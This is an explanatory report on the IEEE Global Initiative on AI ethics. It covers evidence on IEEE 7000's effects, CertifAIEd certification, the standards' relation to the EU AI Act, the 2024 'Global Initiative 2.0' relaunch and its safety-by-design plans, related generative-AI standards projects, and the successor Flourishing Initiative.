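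This improves on the original principle because two assessors checking whether a robot keeps a record of events should agree on the answer. Explanations are harder to assess, especially for large language models, because an explanation that leaves out the actual cause fails the draft's definition of transparency. To apply the standard properly, an assessor would have to test whether the explanations are accurate, which researchers still cannot do reliably. Winfield and colleagues accepted that transparency can be very difficult to build into neural networks.

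Other researchers have adopted the definition. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which presents a framework for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, uses a matching one. This shows scholarly influence, but not that any manufacturer has made its products more transparent.

### Evidence of use and effect

The best test of the ideas behind IEEE 7000 is a study of 71 master's students in information systems. For *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) gave each student one of three products to plan: a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine system. The students first made a conventional product roadmap, based on technology, competition and customers' needs. After six hours of teaching on the three moral theories, they planned the product again using the ethical questions.

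The roadmaps contained an average of 5 value ideas and mentioned no harmful effects. In the ethical exercise, the students added about 18 value ideas, 10 possible harms and 5 groups of people whom the product might affect. The researchers counted only ideas that the student had not already mentioned. The exercise's one clear weakness was that only about 1% of the value ideas concerned the environment.

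The difference is large but probably exaggerates the method's advantage. Every student did the roadmap first, so they had more training and more time with the product when they reached the ethical questions. Students also had instructions to look for harms in the ethical exercise but not in the roadmap task, which may explain part of the result. Bednar and Spiekermann urged caution because they had not randomized the order. They tested only the search for values, not the later steps of IEEE 7000, and nobody built the products to see whether they turned out better.

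Accounts from organizations are more realistic but less rigorous. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the method brought an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would use it again. At a telemedicine company, however, the business purpose was already fixed when the ethical work began, and managers were reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend starting as early as possible. They also acknowledge that a company may have to give up suppliers who will not open their systems to inspection.

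In Austria, Tyrol's regional innovation agency used IEEE 7000 to design a hub where businesses and public bodies share data. Its project leader told IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* that the team had turned values such as fairness and sovereignty into system requirements. The consultancy msg Plaut held IEEE 7000 workshops for a private education provider that was planning business software with an AI assistant. In another IEEE Europe interview, the consultancy said the workshops had helped build trust, including with the client's works council. The City of Vienna made the standard part of its 2023 strategy agenda, according to WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*.

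These cases show that people outside the working group use the standard, but none includes a measured result, and the people describing them had reasons to present the work favorably. The cases are also concentrated in Austria, where Spiekermann has her university post, which suggests that adoption has depended heavily on her and her colleagues.

To widen the audience for its standards, IEEE began offering selected standards on AI ethics and governance free of charge in January 2023, including IEEE 7000. It later entered more than 100 AI-related standards in the International AI Standards Exchange, launched in 2025. Both steps make the standards easier to find, but awareness may still be low. The review of AI in power engineering mentioned above, which covers projects authorized as late as 2024, reported no known published IEEE standard directly related to "Responsible AI", although IEEE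 7000 had by then been in print for more than two years. The review may have used the term narrowly.

### Certification

IEEE announced the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) in EAD. The program was to create marks for transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. The program's vice-chair, Ali Hessami, also chaired the IEEE 7000 working group. ECPAIS became IEEE CertifAIEd, which certifies AI systems and authorizes the people who assess them.

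By November 2024 the CertifAIEd program had 167 authorized assessors in 28 countries. That figure measures the program's capacity to assess products, and it could grow without more products passing. IEEE SA also combined CertifAIEd with a specification from VDE, a German engineering association, and the Positive AI framework to produce a joint specification for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy.

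### Voluntary standards and European law

IEEE describes the use of its standards as "wholly voluntary" in its legal notice. It does not independently test the soundness of the judgments in them. A company may ignore a standard unless a government writes it into law or a customer requires it in a contract.

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022 through a fast-track procedure. The adoption gave the standard a more widely recognized label, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, but did not make it compulsory.

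The most important legal test is the European Union's AI Act. If a company follows a "harmonized" standard under the act, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Only three European organizations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, can produce harmonized standards, and they do so at the European Commission's request. They can also adopt international standards, so the ISO and IEC edition of IEEE 7000 could enter the European system that way, but adoption alone would not create the presumption.

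Some of IEEE's partners have described a closer connection between the standards and the AI Act. When the free access program began, Andreas Hauser of TÜV SÜD said that the Act, then still a draft, "references many of the components" that IEEE was offering. He saw an advantage for companies that used the standards to prepare for regulation. TÜV SÜD sells testing and certification, so it had a commercial interest in that view. The leader of the Tyrol project went further, saying that the process ensured compliance with the Act. But according to IEEE's own notice, following one of its standards does not amount to complying with the law. A company could still reuse much of the work, since a Value Register contains the kind of risk analysis that a regulator might want to see. It would also have to show separately that it had met each legal requirement.

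## The 2024 relaunch as Global Initiative 2.0

The program's volunteers had finished *Ethically Aligned Design* and proposed their first fourteen standards before chatbots made generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content on request) a mass product in late 2022. IEEE SA responded with a statement on 9 June 2023. According to a summary by IEEE-USA (2024), IEEE's American branch, IEEE SA said that large language models had prompted worldwide discussion of the benefits and possible harms of AI, and that standards and other measures were needed to ensure scientific integrity and public safety.

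The Executive Committee agreed on a new version of the program that year, and the Industry Connections governance board renewed the charter on 8 April 2024. The renewal was formally routine. IEEE listed it under the program's old name, alongside renewals for five other groups, including ones on high-power vehicle charging and mobile energy storage.

IEEE renewed the two-year charter again in spring 2026, this time under the name "IEEE Global Initiative 2.0". IEEE filed a nearly identical list of approvals under March, without an exact date. The program was still active in November 2026, when it was the fourth-oldest entry on IEEE SA's *Current Industry Connections Activities*. Its one-line description there refers only to the ethics of "autonomous systems", not to generative AI.

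### Four lines of work

IEEE SA has set out four areas of work for the renewed program, though it may still change them. A subgroup would explore a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models. Under the Industry Connections rules, the subgroup could propose these standards but not write them.

Volunteers would also develop "toolkits" for particular industries and parts of government. IEEE SA wants them to offer practical guidance that fits its certification and impact assessments, and to promote a "do no harm" philosophy. It has not said what they will contain. A toolkit for hospitals, for example, might explain which standards apply to a diagnostic system and what evidence to request from the seller.

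A community of "AI Safety Champions", built on the program's existing network, would share good practice and offer expertise inside and outside IEEE. IEEE SA gives no criteria for becoming a champion. Finally, a campaign would promote the IEEE 7000 series and the related certification tools, and show how to use them in more than one field.

IEEE SA also considers AI's role in spreading disinformation an urgent problem, but none of the four areas deals specifically with it. One of the original fourteen standards projects, P7011 on the trustworthiness of news sources, comes closest to addressing it but is still unfinished.

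### Beyond risk framing

The program also plans a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", meant to persuade people to stop "merely mitigating risks" and build safety into AI systems from the start. IEEE SA calls this a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design", but defines neither term. Its explanation of the report breaks off mid-sentence: "This paradigm shift challenges the risk-centric."

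As part of its reasoning, IEEE SA says on the group's website that safety is a well-established concept in reliability engineering, but that people often misunderstand or misuse it when they discuss sociotechnical systems, where technology interacts with people and institutions. A chatbot can run without any technical fault and still give a patient dangerous advice.

A separate IEEE project, P3462, is a more concrete example of safety by design. It will recommend ways to guard against child sexual abuse when developing, deploying and maintaining generative models. According to IEEE SA, it covers text, images, video and audio, and applies whether or not a developer releases its model openly.

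Suppose a company is building an image generator. If it manages the risk only after training, it might block certain requests, scan the output for abusive images and ban users who try to make them. If it follows safety by design, it would start by removing abusive images from the training data. Before release, it would also consider how easily someone could misuse the model and whether to let people download it. These early decisions matter most for a downloadable model, because users can switch off its filters on their own computers, while adding an ability the model never learned takes more work. Even with clean training data, the company would still need filters and monitoring, because a model can combine harmless material in harmful ways. The omitted chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* on advanced AI had treated these measures as a backup.

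Risk-based regulation has become common. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* cites the European Union's AI Act, the Biden administration's rules for US federal agencies and a unanimous United Nations resolution as policies shaped by concern about risk. The AI Act places many of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which can encourage companies with other systems to do nothing. In *Responsible AI governance shouldn't start — much less end — at legal compliance*, Leong and Kumarasamy report that clients outside the high-risk category have been asking why they need to act at all. They consider that attitude unsafe for consumers and bad for business. A safety principle that applied to every system would remove this reason for inaction.

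But risk-based regulation can start before a product exists. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison of AI with other safety-critical industries by the think tank CFG, found that government agencies in those industries commonly define an acceptable level of risk. The agencies weigh a technology's advantages against its possible harm, and developers must show that their products are suitably safe. Inspectors then check the products at the start and later. A company that faces such a test has a strong reason to think about safety during design.

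Regulators also have to decide how much safety is enough. No image generator is perfectly safe, so a literal "safety first" rule would ban them all, and any weaker rule requires a judgment about acceptable risk. Risk categories let an agency with few inspectors focus on medical systems instead of spam filters. CFG's main concern about AI is that companies largely regulate themselves, and a voluntary design principle would not change that.

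IEEE itself still uses risk-based approaches. Two days after the 2024 renewal, IEEE-USA advised the US Agency for International Development to combine a "risk-based approach" with an "impact-based approach", which would assess effects on people's well-being. That December, IEEE approved IEEE SA's P3511 project, *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which covers the whole life of a system. An earlier project, IEEE P3396, treats risk and safety within one framework, according to the AI Standards Hub. Under IEEE 7000, design teams also identify threats and plan controls before they build anything. The planned report will therefore need to explain how safety by design differs from risk management that begins early.

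### Who leads the renewed program

It is unclear who leads Global Initiative 2.0. The program presumably has a chair, because the Industry Connections rules assign formal duties to the chair, but IEEE SA names neither a chair nor a director in its descriptions of the program. IEEE SA also does not say who sat on the Executive Committee when the committee agreed to the relaunch.

An older IEEE page lists Havens and Chatila in their original posts. Havens has since moved to sustainability work, and it is unclear whether Chatila is still chair.

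### What had appeared by December 2026

No published copy of "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance" had been found by early December 2026. In October, IEEE SA still said that the program "will work on" it. The volunteers may have a draft that only members can see. IEEE SA's page may also omit finished work, because its description of the program as "running for over eight years" suggests that the text dates from around 2024.

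The same caution applies to the program's other promises. Only the program's own pages mention the AI Safety Champions, and those pages list no finished toolkits. According to IEEE's *SusTech Talk December 2025* (2025), Havens's current program, Planet Positive 2030, has been planning "toolkits" for communities, but these are based on that program's own report and should not count as an output of Global Initiative 2.0. IEEE SA has continued to promote the 7000 series, for instance in *IEEE Standards commitment to advancing AI governance includes impactful contributions*, but it was already doing so before the relaunch, so this publicity does not show that the planned campaign took place.

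IEEE has started several standards on generative AI, but other parts of the organization sponsor them. The AI Standards Committee in the table belongs to the IEEE Computer Society, and the Social Implications committee belongs to the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology.

| Project | Subject | Start approved | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P7018 | Security and privacy of generative pretrained models | June 2023 | AI Standards Committee |
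| P3462 | Child safety in generative models | March 2024 | AI Standards Committee |
| P3511 | Risk management for generative AI | December 2024 | AI Standards Committee |
| P3953 | Safe deployment of conversational AI | February 2026 | Social Implications committee |
| P7022 | Trustworthy generative AI in enterprises | March 2026 | Both committees |

P7018 is the project most easily credited to Global Initiative 2.0 by mistake, because its number is in the 7000 series. Its working group, chaired by Hang Su, is to write a framework for reducing security risks and leaks of private data when organizations develop, deploy or use generative models. The framework will include ways to evaluate transparency and explainability. IEEE SA approved the project on 29 June 2023, more than nine months before the program's renewal, and the standard was still unfinished in May 2026. Members of the Global Initiative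 may have discussed or supported P7018 in 2023, but there is no evidence that the program started it.

P3953 and P7022 began after the relaunch, so the program's subgroup could have suggested them, but there is no evidence that it did. Lydia Kostopoulos chairs the group for P3953, which will describe ways to limit a language model so that it is safe and reliable in a product for the public. IEEE SA excludes deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, from this project.

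P7022 calls for evidence that an outsider could check, including records of a system's operation and saved versions of the tests used to evaluate it. It also requires continuous monitoring. But IEEE SA leaves out controls on multi-step autonomous planning, which are important for AI agents that carry out long tasks. A new Industry Connections group on agentic AI may address these controls.

In October, soon after the relaunch, another IEEE group released an exploratory white paper on AI safety, *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024). Marina Cortês chairs the group, P3395, which works on safeguards for AI models. The paper compares approaches to regulation and discusses accountability, privacy, data rights and misuse, with particular attention to the stability of global infrastructure. In 2016 the Global Initiative's committees would have been the obvious place for such a paper, but by 2024 the program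 was one of several IEEE groups working on these questions.

### The Flourishing Initiative and other successors

A separate group now handles the program's work on well-being. The group began as the IEEE Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Well-being Initiative, which dates to 2020, judging by its project number. Digital Watch's *IEEE Standards Association announces three new AI initiatives* reported its launch alongside a group on AI in finance and another that would develop a framework for assessing AI risks. Neither of those groups was on IEEE SA's list of current activities in November 2026.

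On 19 June 2025 IEEE renewed the well-being group as the Global AIS Flourishing Initiative. IEEE SA has since also used the name "AIS for Global Flourishing Collaborative". Its *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS) Communities* lists the group alongside Global Initiative 2.0, not as part of it.

The group continues the work of IEEE 7010, the standard on well-being, and of the well-being chapter in *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE SA's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* defines "flourishing" to include both individual well-being and the social, institutional and ecological conditions that people depend on. The group wants developers to consider effects that measures of accuracy and efficiency miss, such as damage to mental health or to trust in institutions. It plans to recommend indicators, write guides for using them and propose extensions to IEEE 7010.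 IEEE SA says some guides could be for schools, local governments and faith-based institutions.

The broader definition makes measurement harder. A company can ask chatbot users whether they feel lonelier than they did six months ago, but it would need a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot was responsible. Trust in a country's institutions depends on so many things that no company could easily isolate its product's effect. The initiative will have to solve this problem before its indicators can show that a system has improved society.

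Its leaders are easier to identify than those of Global Initiative 2.0. In *For a while, I thought I was looking for an AI board*, adahparris, a participant, names Iliana Grosse-Buening and Tamara Lechner as co-chairs. IE University's *UNESCO Chair in AI Ethics & Governance launches the Responsible Tech Salon* describes Grosse-Buening as a social entrepreneur who works on digital well-being.

The same participant, adahparris, helped create a subcommittee on "Ecological Regeneration and Planetary Care", partly out of dissatisfaction with AI ethics that put humans at the center and reflected the views of richer countries. adahparris says that people in India and Africa who help train AI systems are often among those most harmed by the mining and energy use that these systems require, and wants the group to draw on traditional ecological knowledge as well as Western scholarship. Commenters had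 also found the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* too Western, but the new subcommittee also questions the priority that the report gave to human well-being.
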